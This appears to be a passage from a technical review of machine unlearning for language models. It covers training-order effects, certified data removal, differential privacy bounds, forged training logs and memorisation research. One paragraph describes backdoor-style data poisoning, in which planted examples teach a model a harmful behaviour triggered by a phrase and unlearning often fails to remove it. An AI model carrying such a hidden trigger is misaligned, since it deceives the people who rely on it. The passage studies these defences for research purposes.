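The two copies should arguably have different references, since a developer who retrained them would presumably keep each one's order of stages. Even with separate references, many steps of gradient ascent eventually leave at least one model far from its own reference, because the distance between the references stays fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. This argument is weaker for the first few steps, which matter most in practice because prolonged gradient ascent ruins a language model anyway.

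For those early steps, Yu and colleagues turned to experiments on language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between one and fourteen billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, learning about TOFU's fictitious authors, solving school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. They then used three local methods (gradient ascent, NPO and a simplified version, SimNPO) to unlearn the refusals. The table shows how much gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal, so higher numbers mean more forgetting. The two largest models used a smaller step size, so the results are best compared within each row.

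| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The same data and unlearning procedure led to very different amounts of forgetting, and the side effects also varied. For the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy in mathematics by 22.5 points when the refusals had come third, but raised it by 5.9 points when they had come first.

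Forgetting was usually slowest when the refusals had come last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They report one exception among the fifteen combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. The effect matters for benchmarks because most of them apply unlearning immediately after the model learns the forget set. Their results may not carry over to a company that receives a deletion request after several further stages of training.

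Training order also affected how widely the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of an unsafe reply and a refusal, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the phrasings, the target. The other phrasing also became less likely than the refusal only in the two orders where the model had learned the target first. The result is tentative because the experiment used forty prompts and one model, but it suggests that the same method can remove an idea from one model and only a particular phrasing from another.

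The language-model experiments show that the outcome depends on training history, which the method ignores. They don't measure how far each model ended up from a reference retrained in its own order, so the claim that local methods miss the reference rests more on the theorem than on the experiments. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover methods that use the retain set, methods that change the original training to prepare for deletion, as SISA and replay do, or certified procedures that assume more access to the model or data. Many methods in use are not strictly local, because they mix in some retained text to protect the model's general ability.

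A developer who has kept a checkpoint from just before the model was trained on the unwanted data can come much closer to the reference than one who has only the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU and then on about twenty million tokens of web text. They then used model state arithmetic to remove a tenth of the TOFU authors. Forget quality was 0.70 with a checkpoint from just before the TOFU training, but about 0.000000001 with one from just after.

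### Applying the standard to knowledge and skills

All three benchmarks introduce the unwanted material in a late, separate stage, so producing a reference model takes at most one more round of fine-tuning. A model learns virology throughout pretraining, so there is no late stage to repeat, and a checkpoint from before it had learned any virology would have learned hardly anything else. To produce a reference model, developers would have to choose which documents to leave out and then pay for a second pretraining run.

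Yoon and colleagues respond to the general complaint about cost by arguing that a standard can be right even when it is too expensive to apply. Where full retraining is out of reach, they recommend that researchers use the best available substitute and state what it approximates. The substitute might be a repeat of the fine-tuning stage, a smaller model retrained from scratch, or the last checkpoint before the data was added. This is a good answer for data removal, because the substitute approximates something definite. For knowledge removal, a small retrained model would still depend on somebody's choice of which documents to leave out, and it might lack the knowledge simply because it is small.

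Even a model that perfectly matches the retrained one might not give a safety team what it wants. According to Yoon and colleagues, if the same information appears elsewhere in the remaining data, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to give it. A model that explains how to make a virus more transmissible would pass if the retrained model explains it too. The retrained model may also invent plausible answers where it lacks evidence, and a correctly unlearned model would do the same. Yoon and colleagues accept both consequences and regard requiring a model not to answer as a matter of policy. Benchmarks for removing real-world or hazardous knowledge, such as RWKU and WMDP, therefore don't use a retrained model and instead test what the unlearned model can still answer.

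Comparison with a retrained model can still settle a dispute about a skill if the forget set is clear. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical solutions (reasoning traces) without permission. The model could refuse to answer the copied problems but keep the skill it gained from them, so Yoon and colleagues propose testing it on new problems of a different kind and comparing its results with those of a model retrained without the traces.

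Suppose the model solved 40% of the new problems before the developer added the traces and 60% afterwards, and a model retrained on everything except the traces solves 45%. Successful removal should bring the score down to about 45%. If the score stayed at 60%, the developer would still benefit from the other company's work, however reliably the model refused the copied problems. If it fell to 20%, the model would have lost ability that came from legitimate data. If the retrained model had solved 60% without the traces, the developer could keep that score. A matching score would not be conclusive, since the skill might be hidden, so Yoon and colleagues also recommend training the unlearned model a little further on harmless data. If the skill returns when it would not return in the retrained model, some of the traces' influence remained.

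They argue this case but report no experiment on it. The nearest evidence they cite concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model a harmful behaviour, such as making a particular mistake whenever a trigger phrase appears. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave unlearning methods forget sets containing only poisoned examples, and the methods often failed to remove the behaviour. Removing a gain in reasoning could be harder still, because the traces would have strengthened a skill that the model also learned from other data.

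The comparison gives a clear result for the traces because the developer can list them and knows when they entered training. It measures only what the traces added, which is all the other company can reasonably ask the developer to remove. It would not help a safety team that wanted a model unable to reason about mathematics at all, since the model retrained without the traces would still solve 45% of the problems.

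## What a certificate of removal proves

Checking an unlearned model against a retrained one means training the retrained one first. A certified method replaces that check with a proof, worked out beforehand, that the models it produces will be statistically close to retrained ones. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, called this certified removal and borrowed its form from differential privacy. They define it for one removed example. For a whole forget set S, it requires

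P[M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D \ S) ∈ T] + δ

P[A(D \ S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M(A(D), D, S) ∈ T] + δ

As before, D is the training data, A is the training procedure, and A(D \ S) is a model retrained without the forget set S. M is the removal method, which takes the original model, the data and the forget set as inputs. T is any set of models, such as all those that complete Susan's phone number correctly, and P is a probability over the random choices in training and removal. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

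Suppose 2% of retrained models produce Susan's number. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so at most 2.21% of unlearned models can produce it (plus δ). The second inequality prevents unlearned models from producing it too rarely, by requiring that at least about 1.81% do.

Both inequalities must hold for every choice of T, so they cover every test anyone could run on the model, including membership inference. Suppose someone receives a single model, equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and has to guess which it is. If δ is zero, no strategy can be right with probability above e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% when ε is 0.1 and 73% when ε is 1.

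A model can have parameters close to those of a retrained model and still reveal that a removed example was in its training data. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example has its own parameter. Training makes the parameter non-zero if the example is present and leaves it at zero otherwise. A removal method that shrinks the parameter to 0.001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the example was there. Certified methods therefore add random noise, so that such small leftovers could equally have come from the noise.

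### Removing one example from a convex model

Guo and colleagues' method applies to linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of an input and converts the total into a probability. Training minimises

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w · xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2) ‖w‖²

where w holds the parameters, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and correct label of example i, n is the number of examples, and λ sets a penalty on large parameters. This loss is convex. If one plots it against the parameters, it forms a bowl, and the penalty ensures that the bowl has a single lowest point, w*.

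At w* the slopes contributed by all the examples cancel out. Deleting the last example changes the bowl slightly, so w* now lies a little way up its side. The removal method estimates where the new lowest point is by a Newton step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ, with Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w* · xₙ, yₙ)

Here Δ is the slope that the deleted example and its share of the penalty had contributed, and the Hessian H is a matrix describing the curvature of the remaining loss at w*. In a bowl with constant curvature, dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the bottom.

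Suppose a model with one parameter, w, is fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 by minimizing the sum of their squared distances from w, with no penalty. The minimum is at the mean, 5. To remove the 8, the method computes Δ = 2(5 − 8) = −6 and H = 2 × 3 = 6, which gives w⁻ = 5 − 1 = 4, exactly the mean of the remaining numbers. For squared losses, the Newton step always gives the same result as retraining, so the method needs no noise and ε is zero.

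In logistic regression the curvature changes from place to place, and the step lands slightly off the bottom. The slope that remains there is called the gradient residual, u. If all inputs have length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that

‖u‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C is the steepest slope any one example can contribute and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. For logistic regression C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), which shrinks as the dataset grows.

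Even a tiny gradient residual can reveal the deleted example by its direction. To hide it, the developer adds a random term b · w to the loss during the original training. After the Newton step, the gradient of this loss on the remaining data is the residual u. The same parameters would exactly minimize the loss if the random vector had been b − u, so retraining without the example could have produced the same model with slightly different noise. If b and b − u were almost equally likely, nobody can reliably tell whether the model was unlearned or retrained.

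When b comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds as long as the residual stays below

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

Guo and colleagues treat this as a removal budget. With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, it is about 2.3. Each deletion adds to a running total of the possible residual, and when the total would exceed the budget, the developer has to retrain from scratch with fresh noise. More noise allows more deletions before retraining but makes the model less accurate. The general bound above was several orders of magnitude too high, so they calculate a tighter one from the data for each deletion.

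Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on a million photographs of scenes. It could absorb over 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, and its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for a classifier with no provision for deletion. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, and retraining took 124 seconds. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest, so a model needs retraining after fewer deletions when the deleted examples are ones it has to memorise.

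The photograph classifier was linear, but its inputs were features computed by a large neural network trained on other, public images. In a test on film reviews, the features came from RoBERTa, a language model. In both cases the certificate covers only the small classifier trained on those features. If RoBERTa had learned something from a copy of one of the reviews on the web, deleting the review from the classifier would not remove it from RoBERTa.

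*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that a single Newton step can be inadequate even for linear models when they have many parameters relative to the amount of data. Certifying the removal of even one example after one step requires so much noise that it damages parts of the model that should stay intact. Certifying removal after two steps requires much less noise.

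### Long sequences of deletions and deletion capacity

In Guo and colleagues' method, the error builds up with every deletion. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) gives a method that prevents this for convex losses. After each request to delete or add an example, the method takes a few ordinary gradient steps from the previous model, enough to guarantee that the updated model is within a known distance of the new lowest point of the loss. It then adds enough Gaussian noise to make all the models within that distance hard to tell apart. Each round of steps pulls the model back towards the lowest point, so neither the error nor the computation per request has to grow with the number of requests.

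Neel and colleagues also distinguish between what a company publishes and what it keeps. A company could publish the noisy model and store the noiseless one as the starting point for the next deletion. The guarantee would then hold for anyone who sees only the published models, but the stored copy might still carry traces of deleted data. They call a method "perfect" if its guarantee covers everything the company stores. They achieve this when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere, but not for convex losses in general. Their proof assumes that nobody chooses what to delete after looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) addresses the case where someone does.

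These guarantees concern similarity to a retrained model, which may itself perform poorly if many examples are gone. *Remember What You Want to Forget*, by Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, therefore introduced deletion capacity, the largest number of examples a method can remove, whichever examples they are, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. Removing more examples can push the loss past that limit, but the certificate remains valid.

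Their example is a model that estimates the average of coin flips. Suppose 1,000 people each contribute one flip of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, and half of the flips are 1s. The model correctly estimates 0.5. If only people with a 1 withdraw, each exact removal lowers the estimate, and the 167th raises the excess squared loss above 0.01. Retraining from scratch would give the same result. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems, no method can remove more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay within the allowance, even with access to all the remaining data.

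For convex losses, they compare a method of their own with a simpler one that makes the model differentially private and ignores which examples people want removed. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the capacities are

differential privacy: n / d^(1/2)

their method: n / d^(1/4)

where d is the number of parameters. With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, that is on the order of 10,000 deletions against 100,000. The gain comes from looking at the forget set. A Newton step that uses the m deleted examples ends up within a distance proportional to m²/n² of the retrained model, and the noise has to hide only that distance. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later settled exactly how many deletions methods based on differential privacy can support.

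Sekhari and colleagues' method also doesn't need the training data at deletion time. It stores the Hessian instead, and whoever requests the deletion supplies the examples. The title of their paper refers to the paradox that the developer has to keep information about the data to delete it later.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many low points, and training may end near any of them. Training also usually stops before reaching the bottom of one, whereas Guo and colleagues' proof treats the trained model as the unique lowest point. A Newton step from where training stops may therefore not lead anywhere near a retrained model. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since it would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with seven billion parameters.

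The proofs also need limits on how steep the loss can be and how fast its slope or curvature can change. Nobody knows useful values of these limits for a large language model. A developer can enforce a limit on steepness by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length, but this changes the training procedure.

Many certified methods need the retained data or detailed statistics about them. The company that trained a model may have these, but someone who downloaded it does not. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses this situation, but any method is limited without the data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same model yet require very different models after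 the same examples are removed.

A model that reports the largest number in its dataset illustrates the problem. Trained on 3 and 9, or on 8 and 9, it reports 9. After someone deletes the 9, the right answer is 3 in the first case and 8 in the second, but no one can tell which from the 9 alone. Radić and colleagues derive lower bounds on the resulting error for several standard learning algorithms. They conclude that models designed for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about their training data than ordinary models do. This would be a drawback for privacy, since an attacker could also find the extra information.

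### Certificates for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, review earlier attempts to go beyond convex losses. All of them required the loss to be smooth, which excludes some common types of network, and most also required the developer to know a number describing how smooth it is. One assumed a unique lowest point. Their own method drops these assumptions and works with any loss and any original training procedure. It starts by clipping the original model's parameters to a total length of at most C₀, and then fine-tunes on the retained data with noise:

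x_(t+1) = x_t − γ (clip(g_t) + λx_t) + noise

where x_t is the model after t steps, g_t the gradient on retained data, γ the step size, and λ a pull towards zero. Clipping limits each gradient to a length of C₁.

To see why this works, imagine running the same procedure twice, once from the original model and once from a model retrained without the forget set. After the initial clipping, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. The clipped gradients can push the two runs only a limited distance further apart at each step, whatever shape the loss has. Meanwhile both runs keep receiving fresh noise, which gradually hides the difference. Without the pull towards zero, T steps are enough for an (ε, δ) guarantee if the variance of the noise at each step is

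σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

With a suitably small step size, the noise per step falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. Fine-tuning between additions of noise can repair some of the damage, which gives the method an advantage over adding all the noise at once. Koloskova and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing baselines.

The theorem covers networks of any size, but a large network must still work after the noise is added. Using more steps reduces the noise needed at each step, but the formula implies that the total added to each parameter over the whole run has a standard deviation of at least 3C₀√ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about ten times C₀, which is the maximum length allowed for the vector of all the parameters. In a model with billions of parameters, the accumulated noise would be vastly larger than the parameters themselves. This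 comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat, because much of the noise may fall in directions that hardly affect predictions, and Koloskova and colleagues use a more refined formula in practice. Still, it suggests why a proof for arbitrary networks doesn't immediately provide a usable method for a large language model.

The version that pulls parameters towards zero has a different drawback. Its theorem applies when γλ is between 1/2 and 1, so each step multiplies the current parameters by less than a half before adding anything new. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the original values carries over directly. A developer who followed this formula would be close to training a new model on the retained data, which is the expense that unlearning in a language model was supposed to avoid.

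Koloskova and colleagues' certificate also uses a different reference. Like Sekhari and colleagues, they compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same removal procedure with nothing to remove, so both models contain the noise. A method that set every parameter to zero would satisfy this definition perfectly, because the two resulting models would be identical. The certificate therefore needs separate evidence that the model still works.

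*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent can unlearn data without harming accuracy on new data. Its example is a two-layer network that separates two well-behaved clusters of points. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses the loss of accuracy that noise can cause. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

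Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) would relax the standard instead. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, they argue that the usual definition guards against an unrealistically strong attacker, who may know all of the remaining data. They propose protecting only against someone who obtains whatever the system has stored, so a system that stores less has less information to protect. They give an exact unlearning algorithm on this basis for linear classification. The proposal is more useful to a person worried about a break-in than to someone who wants assurance that the model is as if their data had never been used.

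### Differential privacy and groups of documents

Differential privacy applies the same two inequalities to the training procedure. It requires A(D) and A(D′) to be nearly indistinguishable whenever the datasets D and D′ differ in one example. This is enough for certified removal of one example, since the removal method M can return A(D) unchanged.

A model can allow certified removal without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new input by the most similar one. It is not differentially private, but a developer can remove an example perfectly by deleting it. They place certified removal between differential privacy, which reduces accuracy, and full retraining, which takes a lot of computation.

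In their experiment on photographs of house numbers, with an ε of about 0.1 for ten deletions, a fully private network classified only 22.7% of the images correctly. A linear classifier with Newton-step removal, trained on private features, reached 71.2%.

To cover ten deletions, the fully private network needed a guarantee ten times as strict for each example. The reason is that the factors multiply. Removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of e^ε, removing a second can change it by the same factor again, and k documents together allow a factor of e^(kε). Suppose that a language model has a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each document, which would be strict, and that a safety team wants to remove 500 documents on virology. The guarantee for the group is

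ε = 500 × 0.1 = 50, and e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹

The guarantee would then allow an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability among retrained models to be certain in the existing model. The allowance δ grows too. To keep ε at 0.1 for the whole group, the developer would have needed an ε of 0.0002 per document, and correspondingly more noise in training.

The 500 documents may have had little influence even if the guarantee is useless, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which every document pushes the model in the same direction as far as the limit permits. But a developer who returns the model unchanged can't use the per-document figure as evidence that the group has no influence. Koloskova and colleagues avoid the multiplication because the initial clipping limits the effect of a forget set of any size. Their noise formula has no term for the number of documents, so removing a single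 page requires as much noise as the largest possible deletion.

### What the remaining data still teach

Suppose a certified method works perfectly on a large language model, and a safety team uses it to remove a set of virology documents with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ. The team then asks the model a hazardous question that other training documents also help to answer, and 95% of models retrained without the removed documents can answer it.

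Let T be the set of models that fail to answer. Retrained models fall into T with probability 0.05, so the first inequality gives

P[unlearned model fails] ≤ 1.105 × 0.05 ≈ 0.055

The two inequalities therefore imply that between about 94.5% and 95.5% of unlearned models can answer the question. Nearly all of them still have the hazardous knowledge, even though the removal is certified.

A looser certificate allows more variation. For the same question, the two inequalities together give the following minimums.

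| ε | e^ε | Smallest possible share of unlearned models that can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 63.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4.7% |

The safety team wants the share to be zero. With negligible δ, no value of ε permits that, because the second inequality would require 0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0. A method that reliably stopped the model from answering therefore could not have a certificate for this forget set. As the certificate gets tighter, the share that can answer gets closer to 95%.

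A certified method can still remove knowledge if the retained data don't teach it. If only 1% of retrained models could answer the question, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models could. The rate for retrained models would be that low if the forget set contained the full support set and the model could not work out the answer from anything else.

When the reference also contains noise, as in Koloskova and colleagues' method, the 95% has to refer to retrained models with the same noise. Enough noise could destroy the hazardous knowledge in both models, but because the noise is unrelated to virology, it would probably destroy much harmless knowledge too.

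### The procedure and the finished model

Both inequalities are about probabilities over many possible runs, so they do not classify any particular set of parameters as "unlearned". Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no such classification is possible, because training on different datasets can produce identical parameters. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which introduced SISA, had already noted this possibility in passing.

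Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a castle built from toy bricks lent by many friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder could take the castle apart to get it. If another friend lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder could return that one instead and leave the castle intact. A dishonest builder could also paint a spare brick to look like the one in the castle.

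A developer could falsify the record of a training run by substituting one batch of examples for another. Each update depends on the average gradient over a small batch, and quite different batches can have almost the same average. The developer could find every batch that contained Susan's data and search for a batch without it that gives nearly the same update. The edited record would show a run that never used her data and ended at the existing parameters. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and report that it works on standard models and datasets with a small error at each step. A training log of the kind Abdullah X uses for replay could therefore help an honest developer delete data without proving to an outsider that the deletion took place.

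They conclude that this invalidates all existing approximate methods that judge success by the finished parameters. The argument is convincing against claims that data is gone based on the distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model. It is weaker against certified removal, which already defines success by the procedure. The two inequalities can hold only if removal and retraining often lead to the same models, so shared parameters are expected when a certificate holds.

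Certified removal is difficult to verify. An auditor who receives only the final parameters cannot confirm that the developer drew the noise at random, kept within the removal budget, or included all of Susan's documents in the forget set. Thudi and colleagues recommend that developers use procedures designed for outside inspection. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it ran a particular program correctly.

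A safety team, by contrast, cares about what this particular model can do. It can test this by asking the finished model hazardous questions, without knowing how the developer produced it. If the model answers them, proof that the developer correctly followed a certified procedure would not make the model any safer.

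## What one document contributes: memorised text and widely supported knowledge

How much a model loses when a developer removes a document depends on what the remaining documents also teach. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced the memorisation score to measure this. For a training example i, with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, it is

mem(i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D)] − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f from A(D \ i)]

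where f is a trained model, and A and D are the training procedure and data, as before. Cross-influence, in the form that Triantafillou and colleagues use, makes the same comparison for the answer to a different example, j:

xinf(i, j) = P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D)] − P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f from A(D \ i)]

Suppose Susan's phone number appears on one web page, and 300 documents state that the human heart has four chambers. The probabilities in this table are invented.

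| Document removed | What the model has to complete or answer | Correct with it | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page with Susan's number | The same sentence | 90% | 0% | 0.90 (memorisation score) |
| The page with Susan's number | A reworded request for her number | 60% | 0% | 0.60 (cross-influence) |
| One of the 300 documents | The same sentence | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 (memorisation score) |
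| One of the 300 documents | A reworded question about the heart | 99% | 99% | 0 (cross-influence) |

As with the ten articles that report the same fact, the 300 documents may still matter a great deal as a group.

A score near zero can also mean that the model never learned the example, since both probabilities are then low. This is probably what usually happens with a phone number that appears only once in the trillions of words used to train a large model.

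### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

To explain why accurate models memorise so much, including examples that look useless, Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. In a long-tailed dataset, a few groups are common and many are rare, so some contribute only one example. If such a group makes up about one in n of all cases, where n is the size of the dataset, it will probably turn up again, and memorising its example will help. Memorising an outlier is unlikely to help, because it will probably never turn up again. But a single example doesn't show which kind of group it came from, so a training procedure that memorises the useful examples also has to memorise outliers and, as *SoK* notes, mislabelled examples.

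Feldman proves that a model's expected error is at least

(best possible error) + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ depends on how the group sizes are distributed. As an illustration, he takes 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, with the i-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a model that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. The argument depends on the other groups giving little help with the answer. That is true of a phone number but less so of an ordinary sentence, which a language model can partly predict from grammar and general knowledge.

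Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data, and scored each image by comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not. This avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs because random variation between runs hides the effect of one image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number chosen at random.

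In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, they also found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a test image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Most of these depended on a single training image. The highest influences were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so part of the benefit of memorisation comes from how people collected the dataset.

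Some certified methods delete an example only from a network's last layer. If the earlier layers also trained on that example, this probably leaves most of the memorisation in place. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, using features from a network that had already trained on every image, just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25. When they retrained the whole network, 18,099 did.

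The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports support for Feldman's theory from both image and language tasks, but finds it unclear whether the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

### Memorisation in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the score to text by measuring the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents.

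In a collection of news articles, unusual text scored highest, such as tables, passages in capital letters and pages that mixed languages. Reports of particular events came next, and one about a student's suspension scored 0.28. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because many other notices followed the same template. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39.

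Recitation follows the opposite pattern, since models are more likely to recite text that appears often in their training data. A model may therefore recite a passage word for word even though every copy of it has a memorisation score near zero, and deleting one copy would then have almost no effect.

Most of the cross-influence that Zhang and colleagues found was between documents with shared wording. An article about archaeologists in Israel had an influence of 0.38 on an identical article at another web address. A report of a turkey recall, with a memorisation score of 0.21, had an influence of only 0.04 on another outlet's report of the same recall. Zhang and colleagues expected larger models to show influence between documents that share a meaning but not their wording. The method probably overstates the memorisation of text with one or two copies, because each model trained on only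 a quarter of the collection, and a model that lacked one copy often lacked the others too.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model contains information about a text if it helps to compress that text. They subtract the part of this information that a reference model with broader training could also predict, because that part is general knowledge. For example, a model that correctly completes "2 to the power of 100 is" may be able to do the arithmetic without having memorised the answer.

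Small models trained on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, reached a storage limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from synthetic facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained about 0.8 for another family of models. Even at the highest figure, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the model could store a great many phone numbers but not the full detail of the average page in its training data.

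On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they approached this limit and then relied more on general patterns. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, they could complete passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that generalisation explains all successful extraction in that case. Their formula also predicts that a standard membership test would do no better than chance on the average document in a modern language model's training data. If so, a developer could pass such a test without removing anything. An unusual or often repeated document may still leave a detectable trace.

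### How many documents support a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. For the question of where Dante was born, any document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts as relevant. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On a similar set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so these questions were not simply harder.

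The counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. *LMEnt* (2025) provides more accurate counts by tracking mentions of people, places and things instead of matching strings.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy. They took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a web dataset, and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those with few, which the original model also answered poorly. Removing the support for several hundred trivia questions meant deleting about 30% of C4, although a more precise search would have removed less.

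Models seem to need repetition to learn a fact reliably. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added paraphrases of invented texts to the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, adjusting their number during training. It estimates that the model needed about 0.003% of its training data, or 6.5 million tokens, to learn the facts in one text robustly. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), models learned facts less well from one passage than from ten paraphrases. Late in pretraining, a fact presented once could even end up less probable than before. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept updated knowledge about a subject was how often that subject appeared in pretraining.

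### Documents that teach a procedure

A skill may depend on documents that never mention the problem the model is solving. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. Without retraining the models, they used the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the probability of each answer would change if a document counted for slightly more in training.

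The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the answer appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although some of the answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included formulas and computer code for finding a slope from two points. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones.

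Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on a few rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and had such consistent influence across questions. With the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, which fits the theory less well, though the difference may be noise. The questions were also very simple, so the findings may not extend to harder tasks such as planning an experiment.

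If they do, deleting every document that contains the answer to a hazardous question might remove the fact but leave the model able to work it out. The developer would also have to remove the documents that teach the method, and many of these could be ordinary code or mathematics.

### A toy model of removal

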